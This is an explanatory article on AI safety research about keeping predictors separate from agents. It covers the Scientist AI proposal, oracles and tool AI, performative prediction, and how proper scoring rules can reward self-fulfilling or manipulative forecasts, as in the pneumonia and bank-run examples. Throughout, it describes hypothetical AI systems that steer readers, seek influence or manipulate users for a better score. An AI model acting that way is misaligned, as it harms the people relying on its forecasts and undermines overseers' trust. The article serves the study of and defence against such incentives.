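# Separating prediction from action in AI systems: does it remove the incentive to manipulate outcomes?

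## Predictors, agents and the incentive to influence outcomes

Separating prediction from action is an approach to AI safety in which developers build a powerful system that only estimates probabilities and explains its estimates, and keep it apart from anything that pursues goals in the world. Proponents expect such a system to have no reason to deceive people or steer events, because its training gives it no stake in what happens. The idea goes back at least to debates in the early 2010s about question-answering machines. Its most developed version is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit he launched in 2025. But forecasts affect what happens, because people read them and change their plans. Under some arrangements, a forecasting system can score better by changing events than by describing them well.

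The proposals respond to the fear that a capable goal-seeking system may try to keep running, gather resources and avoid correction, even if nobody asked it to. Doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument at length and proposes getting many of the benefits of AI from systems that have no goals.

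### One task done two ways

For a patient with pneumonia, a predictor might read the chart and the treatment the doctors have planned, and output a 70% chance of recovery within thirty days. An agent reads the same chart and orders a drug because it predicts the drug will bring about recovery. The two systems could contain identical medical knowledge, such as the estimates that drug A gives a 70% chance of recovery and drug B an 80% chance. The agent has one further step, in which it picks the drug with the higher chance and orders it.

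A predictor outputs a probability or an explanation, while an agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. The distinction does not depend on what the system forecasts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) stress that an honest predictor can forecast how agents plan and deceive, and even the effects of its own published answers. It remains a predictor as long as it does not choose those answers for their effects.

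This is harder to see once the patient reads the forecast. Suppose a low predicted chance of recovery discourages patients, who then stop taking their tablets. An agent with recovery as its goal would report a higher chance than it had calculated, and would stop doing so if patients never saw the forecast. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a test for agency along these lines, in which a system is, roughly, an agent if it would change its behavior when its actions affected the world differently. The test is rough, since a predictor's forecast may also change when patients start reading it, simply because their prospects have changed.

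### What training rewards

Whether developers end up with a predictor or an agent depends largely on training. Training adjusts the many numbers in a neural network to improve a score, and the rule that computes this score is called the training objective. Developers usually train a language model first to predict how a truncated text continues. Later, they often switch to an objective that favors answers human raters like.

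In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, describes a chatbot that generates thousands of responses and receives a virtual reward or penalty for each. In the general form of the method, the system learns to maximize its total expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. Anything that happens after an output can therefore affect the reward. If a hospital trained a treatment agent on recoveries, the reward would arrive weeks after the prescription and depend on how the prescription had affected the patient.

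A probability forecast can be graded too, by a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened. The Scientist AI is meant to produce one such forecast, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a body of evidence. It is computed by giving each candidate theory a starting weight, called its prior, multiplying that weight by the probability the theory assigned to the observed evidence, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

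In an invented example, a patient's pneumonia is equally likely to be bacterial or viral before any test. A blood marker then comes back high, which happens in 80% of bacterial cases and 20% of viral ones. Multiplying each rate by the initial probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to probabilities of 0.80 for bacterial and 0.20 for viral. If 90% of bacterial patients recover on the planned antibiotic, and 40% of viral patients recover regardless, the forecast chance of recovery is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. A system that used only the more likely theory would forecast 90%. Bengio and Cohen's group consider this averaging a safety advantage, because a system that commits to one of several plausible theories can be confidently wrong about a danger.

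In their design, shorter theories get larger priors, and the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. The posterior also appeals to them because, given a prior and a body of evidence, every question has exactly one correct answer, and a system that outputs this answer has no latitude to pick a different one for its effects. The answer may still be false if the evidence is thin or the prior is poor. A real network only approximates the answer, because nobody can enumerate all the theories, and some of the latitude returns wherever the approximation is loose. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that researchers have so far tried the relevant approximation methods only on specialized theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

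### The three components of agency

*The Scientist AI*, by LawZero researchers (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), breaks agency into three components, each of which a system can have more or less of.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favor behavior that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

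A system counts as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess engine meets this criterion because it prefers winning to losing. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, has no such preference if its objective is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. Giving one category double weight creates a preference. For example, a tumor classifier that loses twice as many points for a missed tumor will lean toward reporting tumors.

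A language model has no goal when considered only as a model of its training text, but developers can easily give it one through reinforcement learning or a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model and determines how its answers are used. A prompt that describes a goal may be enough, because humans, who are agents, wrote the training text.

This list leads to the claim that removing any one component substantially lowers the risk. For example, an intelligent, strongly goal-directed system cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and an intelligent system with vast affordances has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no goals. The 2025 paper went further, claiming that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers the paper describes, so eliminating one would deal with most ways of losing control. Its design still restricts both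 affordances and goal-directedness, because safety engineering calls for redundancy, but allows intelligence to increase.

Restricting a predictor's affordances cannot remove all of its influence, because a predictor is useless unless someone reads its output, and that reader is an affordance. The 2025 paper notes that a system confined to an isolated computer can still act through the operators who talk to it. Even a single number can have large effects if a finance ministry relies on it. Safety therefore depends mostly on the predictor having no goals. In the classifier example, the classifier has no incentive to affect whether a patient has a tumor partly because its output cannot cause one. If the output can change the outcome, the same scoring rule may no longer be neutral between outcomes.

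### Influence, incentive and manipulation

Influence is any effect that a system's output has on the world, whether or not the objective rewards that effect. A rain forecast that millions of people read has a lot of influence. Commuters carry umbrellas, farmers put off the harvest and couples move weddings indoors. None of this makes rain more or less likely, so if the weather service grades its model on whether rain fell, these effects can't improve the grade.

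A system has an incentive to influence an outcome if its objective or training process lets it score better by changing that outcome. Carroll and colleagues similarly define a behavior as incentivized if it increases the reward, or reduces the penalty, that the system receives during training. They describe a way to look for incentives using a diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows lead from the system's decision, through everything in between, to its score. If a path from the decision to the score passes through a person's beliefs or habits, the system can raise its score by changing them.

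The main illustration is a recommender that picks posts for a user over many rounds and adds up the reward. Today's posts change the user, which changes how the user responds tomorrow, and those responses set tomorrow's reward. The recommender therefore has an incentive to turn the user into someone whose engagement is easier to get. A longer horizon makes this worse, since a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in one step but might in a thousand. If the objective counted only the reward from the current post, the path through the user's future habits would disappear. The diagram for the rain forecast has no path from the forecast through the umbrellas to the score, because the forecast affects the umbrellas and the rain affects the score, but the umbrellas do not affect the rain.

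Manipulation is steering people or events through the choice of output because this serves the system's own objective, so accidental influence does not count. Carroll and colleagues make the same distinction using the term "intent", which they ascribe to a system if its behavior can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They add that ascribing intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status. Intent is hard to measure because existing definitions tend to require access to how the system represents the world, which is not readily accessible in language models.

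Other definitions are narrower. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reserves the term for covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and Carroll and colleagues discuss covertness and harm as further conditions a definition might include. The broader sense suits predictors better, because a system that chooses its forecasts to be self-fulfilling is a problem even if it does so openly and harms nobody in a given case.

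A system can have an incentive to manipulate outcomes and never act on it, perhaps because it has too little data, too little training or too small a network, or because training got stuck on a mediocre strategy. Manipulative behavior can also appear when the objective does not reward its effects. Language models, for example, learn manipulative ways of talking from internet text. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, though they have not measured that share.

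### Oracles, tools and the Scientist AI

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper analyzes ways to control such a system and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In terms of the three components, allowing only answers reduces the system's affordances but does not change its goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some ways an oracle could still gain from influence. The oracle might steer users into asking easy questions through its responses, or it might make the world simpler so that questions about it are easier to answer.

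Tool AI was an attempt to design AI without goals. Karnofsky argued for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 review of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's model for it was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. It has no incentive to mislead the driver. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data, but a tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky considered the oracles in the existing literature to be agents confined to a box, and thought a tool would not need a box because it would not want anything.

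Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a planning tool already searches for effective actions and, in any hard domain, cannot check them all, so its proposals depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. If the program chooses how to explain its plan by predicting the user's reaction, it is also choosing an output for its effect on a person. A program rewarded for good results may say something false that leads the user to act well, while one rewarded for the accuracy of the user's beliefs may favor outcomes that are easy to describe accurately. The phrase "only makes suggestions" therefore describes a program's output but not how the program selects it, though this does not prove that every tool would go wrong.

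Bengio's group published the Scientist AI proposal in February 2025. The proposed system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The group wants to use it to speed up scientific research, to help build more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. On June 3, 2025, LawZero (2025) announced its founding, with a technical team of over 15 researchers and donors that included the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Booth put the money raised at nearly $30 million, compared with roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the latest research had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

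According to the July 2026 paper, researchers studying oracles used to ask how to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas LawZero wants to train the system so that preferences are very unlikely to develop. The design relies on labeling training text to distinguish claims from facts, and on a training process in which the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor the process produces.

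Whether that works depends on whether the objective rewards influence and whether the trained system seeks it, meaning that it picks its outputs for their effects. The first question can often be answered mathematically, given the scoring formula, the outcomes a forecast can affect and the data that flow back into training. The second needs separate evidence, because training may fail to find a strategy that the objective would reward. Training may also produce an inner optimizer, a goal-seeking process inside the network that nobody specified, even if the objective doesn't reward influence. For the patient with pneumonia, the questions are whether a self-fulfilling gloomy forecast would earn the predictor a better score, and whether the predictor has learned to give such forecasts.

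## How scoring a forecast can reward changing the outcome

Developers who want honest probabilities from a predictor usually grade it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the predictor its best expected score when it reports its own estimate of the probability. The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. If patients read and respond to their forecasts, the same formula can reward the predictor for reporting a probability that differs from its own estimate.

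### How a proper scoring rule works

Suppose a predictor believes that a pneumonia patient has an 80% chance of recovery. The simplest way to score its forecast would be to give it points equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. But then a report of 100% would earn 0.8 points on average, and an honest report of 80% only 0.68, so this rule would reward exaggeration.

The quadratic rule corrects this by charging for confidence. If p is the list of reported probabilities and outcome i occurs, the score is

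S(p,i) = 2p_i − ‖p‖²

where p_i is the probability reported for outcome i and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. For a report of 80% recovery and 20% non-recovery, the squares sum to 0.68. The report therefore scores 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if the patient recovers and 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 otherwise. If the true chance of recovery is 80%, these average 0.68. A report of 90% would average 0.66 and a report of 100% only 0.60.

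A rule is strictly proper if the honest report has a higher expected score than every other report, whatever the true probabilities are. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the same rule on a different scale. Another strictly proper rule awards the logarithm of p_i. The standard loss for training language models to predict text is the negative of this score.

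The Brier score has also become a training reward for language models that forecast news events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *FutureWorld* (2026) does the same with questions about events that are still unfolding, and *AlphaBet* (2026) describes proper scoring rules as a way to both test forecasts and train models. As long as nobody acts on such a model's predictions, the rule gives it no reason to misreport its probabilities.

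Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes, without saying so, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules was unusual in stating this assumption explicitly.

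### Forecasts that change the probability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some performative predictions instead make themselves wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends a whole concert crowd down the fastest road, which is then no longer the fastest because of the added traffic.

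*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to scoring rules. It replaces the fixed true probability with a function f(p), the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. The forecaster knows f, but the person relying on the forecast does not.

A fixed point is a forecast with f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people react to it. A performatively optimal forecast maximizes S(p, f(p)), the expected score when the forecast's own effect on the outcome is included. The two definitions coincide when f is constant, as it is for rain.

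The two literatures disagree about whether optimal points or fixed points are preferable. Kehrenberg's survey calls the optimal point typically more desirable because it gives the lowest prediction loss, and a bank that wants its credit model to make few errors might agree. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer fixed points because a reader can rely on a forecast only if the stated probability matches the real one. Another objection to optimality is that a powerful predictor would be choosing among possible futures by how well its forecasts would score in them.

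### A patient who reads the forecast

Suppose the pneumonia patient's chance of recovery depends a little on morale. An honest forecast of 80% leaves it at 80%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the real chance:

f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8)

The only fixed point is 0.8, where the expected quadratic score is 0.680. If the predictor reports 90% instead, the chance of recovery rises to 82% and the expected score to 0.692. The predictor therefore gets its highest expected score by overstating the patient's chances by eight percentage points.

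Here the distortion happens to help the patient. For a sicker patient with a fixed point of 30% and the same sensitivity, the best report is about 23%, which lowers the chance of recovery to just under 29% and raises the expected score from 0.580 to 0.585. So a pessimistic, partly self-fulfilling forecast can earn a predictor a better score, even when the patient has only one fixed point and responds only weakly to the forecast.

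These numbers also follow from the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to show that stable and optimal predictions differ. In both versions, the best report is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as the fixed point is, where a is the sensitivity. At a = 0.2 the factor is 4/3, which turns a distance of 30 points into 40. At a = 0.3 it is 1.75, and the formula gives a report above 100%. The best report for the first patient is then a 100% chance of recovery, although the real chance is only 86%.

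### The bank run

The stakes are higher when several forecasts would come true if announced. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Putting a few announcements into the function and the quadratic rule gives:

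| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, and announcing it makes a run almost inevitable at a bank that would have had only a 10% chance of a run under one honest forecast. Restricting the predictor to honest forecasts would not protect the bank, because forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if announced and would earn the same score.

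A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an Alignment Forum post on the same research, suggests using "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for cases like this, with at least two fixed points, and adds that a unique fixed point is probably safer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the same worry about non-agentic designs such as the Scientist AI. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, the system needs a rule for picking one, and a capable system could in principle influence that choice to get outcomes it favors.

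### Why predictable outcomes score better

For two outcomes, the expected quadratic score of a report p when the true probability is q works out as

1 − 2[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

The first term in the brackets measures the forecaster's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, a measure of unpredictability that is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. In ordinary forecasting q is fixed, so the forecaster can reduce only the error. If the forecast changes q, the forecaster can reduce the variance too. For the first patient, reporting 90% raises the error term from zero to 0.0064 but cuts the variance from 0.1600 to 0.1476, so their sum falls from 0.1600 to 0.1540.

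Other proper rules have a version of the same problem. By a standard theorem, every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve G, whose height at q is the expected score of an honest forecast when the event's true probability is q. A report of p corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at p, and its expected score is the height of that line at q. The line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so honesty is best for any fixed q. But the forecaster would still prefer to forecast an event whose probability is where G is high, because its expected score is higher there.

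*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) makes the more general claim that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme. This holds exactly for rules that treat the outcomes alike, such as the quadratic and logarithmic rules, under which honest forecasts have the lowest expected score at 50%. Under a rule that treats the outcomes differently, the expected score can keep rising with the probability of a run, so that a near-certain run scores well and near-certain calm scores badly. Even then, an intermediate fixed point can never score best. In the bank-run example, any strictly proper rule would give the honest forecast of 60% a lower expected score than at least one of the other two honest forecasts.

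Sometimes no honest forecast is possible, because any forecast leads to an outcome that makes it false. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted mortality above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest number that does not trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients then die. Its expected quadratic score is 0.74, whereas no forecast that triggers the care can have an expected score above 0.18.

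This kind of case can't arise if the response to forecasts is continuous, because a continuous f always has a fixed point. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice, arising whenever decision-makers act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold.

### How common and how large the errors are

The patient's case is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has that probability as its only fixed point but gives a different report a better score. This function can be chosen to dampen the forecast's influence, as in the patient's case. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability one, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is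 performatively optimal.

This is because a small misreport incurs almost no penalty. If the predictor raises its report for the first patient from 80% to 81%, the chance of recovery becomes 80.2%. The lower variance adds 0.0024 to the expected score, while the error subtracts only 0.0001 because the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap. To maximize its expected score, the predictor should keep raising its report until a further increase would add more penalty than it gains from lower variance. Honest reporting is optimal only in special cases, such as when the honest forecast is 50%, where an accurate forecast has its lowest expected score, or when small changes to the forecast don't affect the outcome.

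"Almost never" therefore applies to a world in which forecasts generally matter. The random family gives zero weight to functions that are exactly flat, yet many real questions have them, including whether it will rain. The theorem also does not say how large the errors are. For that, Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between a performatively optimal report and the probabilities it brings about:

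‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / γ

L_f measures the forecast's influence, defined as the most the outcome probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. L_G is the bowl's maximum steepness, which limits how much the forecaster can gain by changing the outcome. γ is the bowl's minimum curvature, which determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. The bound shrinks to zero as influence disappears.

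For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, it limits the gap between the reported and real probabilities to half of L_f. In the patient example, L_f = 0.2, so the limit is ten percentage points, and the actual gap is eight. If the fixed point were 87.5%, the report would be 100% and the real chance 90%, a gap of exactly ten points.

The logarithmic rule does better in this setting because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. Under this rule, the best report for the first patient is about 85.5% and the real chance of recovery is 81.1%, a gap roughly half as large as under the quadratic rule.

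An accurate report can still be far from the only fixed point. When L_f is below 1, the bound on that distance is the previous bound divided by 1 − L_f, which becomes useless as L_f approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the fixed point is 80% but the report with the best expected score is close to zero. The outcome's probability follows the forecast so closely that the low report is nearly correct, and the higher score from a more predictable outcome makes up for the small error.

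### A simulation with five outcomes

The same researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes each to see how large the errors might be with more outcomes. In every world, the resulting probabilities were a linear function of the forecast, given by a random matrix. A program searched for the best report under the quadratic rule. It failed to finish within two minutes in 52 cases, leaving 948 usable runs.

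The mean distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The median error was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The mean distance between the optimal report and the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but they depended somewhat more on how far the fixed point was from giving every outcome the same probability.

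These errors come from a toy model that involved no AI system, and nobody estimated its matrices from the behavior of real readers. Forecasts also strongly influenced outcomes in the simulated worlds. The line the researchers fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, almost three times the influence in the patient example. The simulation suggests that the errors can be substantial when forecasts matter a lot, but a hospital or newspaper could not use it to estimate the size of its own errors.

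### Designing a better rule

The bound depends on the ratio of steepness to curvature, so a designer might look for a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere. Such a rule exists when there are two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use a bowl proportional to e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so raising the constant K makes the gap between report and reality as small as desired.

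However, the exponential rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the gap within one percentage point when influence is at most 0.2, K has to be 20. A misreport of a given size is then penalized 28 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 22,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. A network trained on such scores could learn to predict very well at one end of the scale but poorly at the other. A further theorem shows that, for every rule with a comparable guarantee, this unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

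The exponential rule also doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. Applied to the probability of a bank run, it favors the fixed point at 90%. The designer could apply it to the probability of no run instead, but would need to know in advance which outcome is good.

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world in which forecasts have a given level of influence. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and the bowl, which plots the expected score of an accurate forecast, sits above it. Every such bowl has a contour line with a stretch that bends only gently. Suppose the forecaster moves its report along that stretch, and the outcome probabilities move uphill in response. The tangent plane hardly tilts, so the misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, while the shift in the probabilities raises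 it. With only two outcomes, reports lie on a line, so the forecaster can't move sideways in this way.

It is unclear how much this impossibility result matters in practice. For weak influence, the proof guarantees an unavoidable error of only about 1.3% of L_f, which is a fraction of a percentage point for a sensitivity like the patient's, though the true minimum may be higher. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a designer who knew something about how people react to forecasts might do better.

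Boeken and colleagues remove the reward for predictability directly by subtracting the outcome's variance from the loss, which leaves only the forecaster's error. Any fixed point then gets a perfect expected score, including the honest forecast of 60% in the bank-run example. The designer cannot calculate the variance from the forecaster's own report, because that would create a new incentive to misreport. If the true chance were 80%, for instance, the best report would be 65%. The designer must instead estimate the variance from observed outcomes, and an unbiased estimate requires at least two outcomes produced under the same forecast.

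This method requires more than one outcome per forecast, so a hospital that gives the same forecast to a hundred similar patients could use it, but a newspaper predicting a run on one bank could not. The forecaster can still choose among fixed points, although the method no longer rewards one choice over another.

### Adding audits

Human experts can be investigated as well as scored. For example, if a financial institution misreports an important figure, investigators can subpoena its documents. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes. An audit is more likely to catch the expert when the forecast is further from the original probability, and an expert who is caught pays a fine.

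In one version, which Chan calls drift, the real probability moves part of the way toward the forecast, as it does for the pneumonia patient. Suppose the chance of detection is the square of the misreport. With no fine, the best report for the first patient is 90%. A fine equal to the worst possible Brier penalty lowers it to about 84%, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 80.6%. No finite fine lowers it to 80%, because as the misreport shrinks, the expected fine shrinks with its square, while the gain from influence shrinks only in proportion to it. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule unless the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

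In the other version, reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. If forecasters call an election almost settled, for example, the favorite's supporters may stay home. In numerical results for three common scoring rules, experts here distort their forecasts in the opposite direction, understating probabilities above 50% and overstating those below. This makes it hard to choose the least harmful rule without knowing how people will react.

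Chan counts a report as honest only if it states the original probability. In the reversion model, however, announcing an original probability of 80% lowers the actual probability to about 69%, so an expert who passes the audit has still published an incorrect forecast. Chan acknowledges that what should count as manipulation remains underexplored.

Paying the expert a fixed salary, with the risk of a fine for misreporting, makes reporting the original probability optimal in both versions. Because the salary doesn't depend on the outcome, the expert has no reason to influence events, and reporting the original probability minimizes the expected fine. This works only if an auditor can detect small misreports, even when a wrong forecast looks as plausible as the right one. The model also assumes that the expert already knows the probability, whereas a real expert would need some incentive to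 work it out. Chan sees no clear way to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

### The forecaster these results assume

These calculations all assume that the forecaster maximizes its expected score and takes its own influence into account. It must predict, at least roughly, how the patient or the depositors will respond to each possible forecast, and use those predictions to choose which forecast to report. Although it outputs only a probability, such a forecaster is an agent in the sense used earlier.

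A predictor graded by the same rule need not behave this way. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training procedures that adjust the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed. Under suitable conditions, these procedures settle on fixed points. But Hudson lists several ways a system could start taking its influence into account without anyone intending it. For example, the network might learn to search for high-scoring reports, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever models scored best after their forecasts were released.

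## Which training methods pass the incentive on

A scoring rule can favor forecasts that change the outcome even if the predictor never learns to give them. Training can teach the predictor to give such forecasts only if their advantage shows up in the data or in the calculation of each adjustment to the predictor. Under the quadratic rule, the pneumonia patient's predictor would score better by reporting 90% than 80%. But if the hospital trains it only on records of patients who never saw a forecast, it will learn to report 80%.

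### The path from answer to score

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed an exact test for incentives based on causal influence diagrams, the same kind of cause-and-effect diagram that Carroll and colleagues use. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable, such as a user's opinion, if being able to choose how its decision affects that variable, with all the decision's other effects unchanged, would make a difference to its expected score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from there to the score.

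If the patient never sees the forecast, the diagram has arrows to the score from both the forecast and the recovery, because grading compares the two. The illness and the treatment affect the recovery, and they also affect the forecast through the patient's chart. No arrows lead from the forecast to the recovery, so the predictor has no incentive to change the recovery, whatever the scoring formula. If the patient reads the forecast, the diagram needs two more arrows, from forecast to morale and from morale to recovery. The forecast can then affect the score by changing the recovery, so the predictor can have an incentive to change it.

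The diagram can't show how strong that incentive is, and it is accurate only if the designer knows the causes. A designer who forgot that nurses read the hospital's forecasts would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that there was no path.

Everitt and colleagues also use the test to redesign a recommender that manipulates its users' opinions to get more clicks. They reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions does not increase its reward. The fix fails if the separate model learned from users whose opinions the recommender had already changed, so they suggest training that model on posts offered one at a time.

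The theorem describes a system that makes the best possible decisions for its score. Training may not produce such a system, and training methods differ in how they treat the same path.

### Learning from past cases

Suppose the hospital trains its predictor on patients it discharged years ago. Each adjustment moves the forecast toward the recorded outcome, which no forecast can change. The predictor therefore has no incentive to manipulate outcomes during training, even if future patients will read the finished predictor's forecasts.

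Such a predictor can still do harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a 2015 study of pneumonia in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than others because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors had relaxed that care because of the prediction, they would have put these patients in danger, even though the model had no incentive to cause this.

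Forecasts based on old data may also become wrong when people read them. Suppose 30% of banks in a similar position suffered a run before the newspaper published any forecasts. A model trained on those cases would forecast 30%, and publishing that forecast would lower the frequency of runs to 24.6% under the bank-run function.

### Retraining on outcomes the forecast has changed

The obvious fix is to retrain the model on the new outcomes, and to do so again after each new forecast has had its effect. Suppose the newspaper covers enough similar banks to measure the frequency of runs accurately, and each new forecast equals the last frequency it observed. Starting from 30%, the forecast drops to 24.6%, then 19.5%, and eventually settles at 10%. Any start below 60% ends at 10%, and any start above 60% ends at 90%. Two starts on either side of the line show how this happens:

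| Rounds of retraining | Forecast, starting at 59% | Forecast, starting at 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 89.4% |

Both newspapers end up with an honest forecast. A difference of two percentage points at the start determined whether most of these banks would fail, even though nobody compared the two futures to see which would score better. When a forecast is close to 60%, chance alone could determine the outcome, because with 100 banks per round the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about five points.

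A forecast is performatively stable if retraining on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Repeated retraining converges to a fixed point from nearby forecasts if the slope of the response function at that point is between −1 and 1. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, but 1.225 at 60%, so a small departure from 60% grows by more than a fifth each round. In the patient example, the slope is 0.2, so a predictor that started at 90% would report 82% after one round and 80.4% after two. Retraining therefore removes the exaggeration that the scoring rule favors.

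Training for stability does not pass on the incentive to exaggerate, because it never collects the information that exaggerating would require. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produced. To find the model with the lowest loss, the developer would need to know how people would have responded to all the others.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast. In Hudson's example of an intensive care unit, a forecast of high mortality leads to extra care that prevents it, so the retrained forecast alternates between 90% and 20% and is wrong every time.

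*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes similar loops in hospitals. A forecast of likely readmission can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast of likely death can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient's death then enters the records as a correct prediction. Retraining can't correct this second forecast, because the records don't show who would have lived with treatment.

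### Gradients that include the forecast's influence

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect the score, and moves the numbers in the direction that improves it. For a forecast that people read, it matters whether this calculation includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the full rate of change of the expected score is

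4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The first part pulls the forecast toward the real probability. The second part is the gain or loss from changing that probability. At the patient's honest forecast of 80%, the first part is zero and the second is 0.24, so a method that follows the full gradient will raise the forecast. It stops at 90%, where the parts are −0.32 and 0.32.

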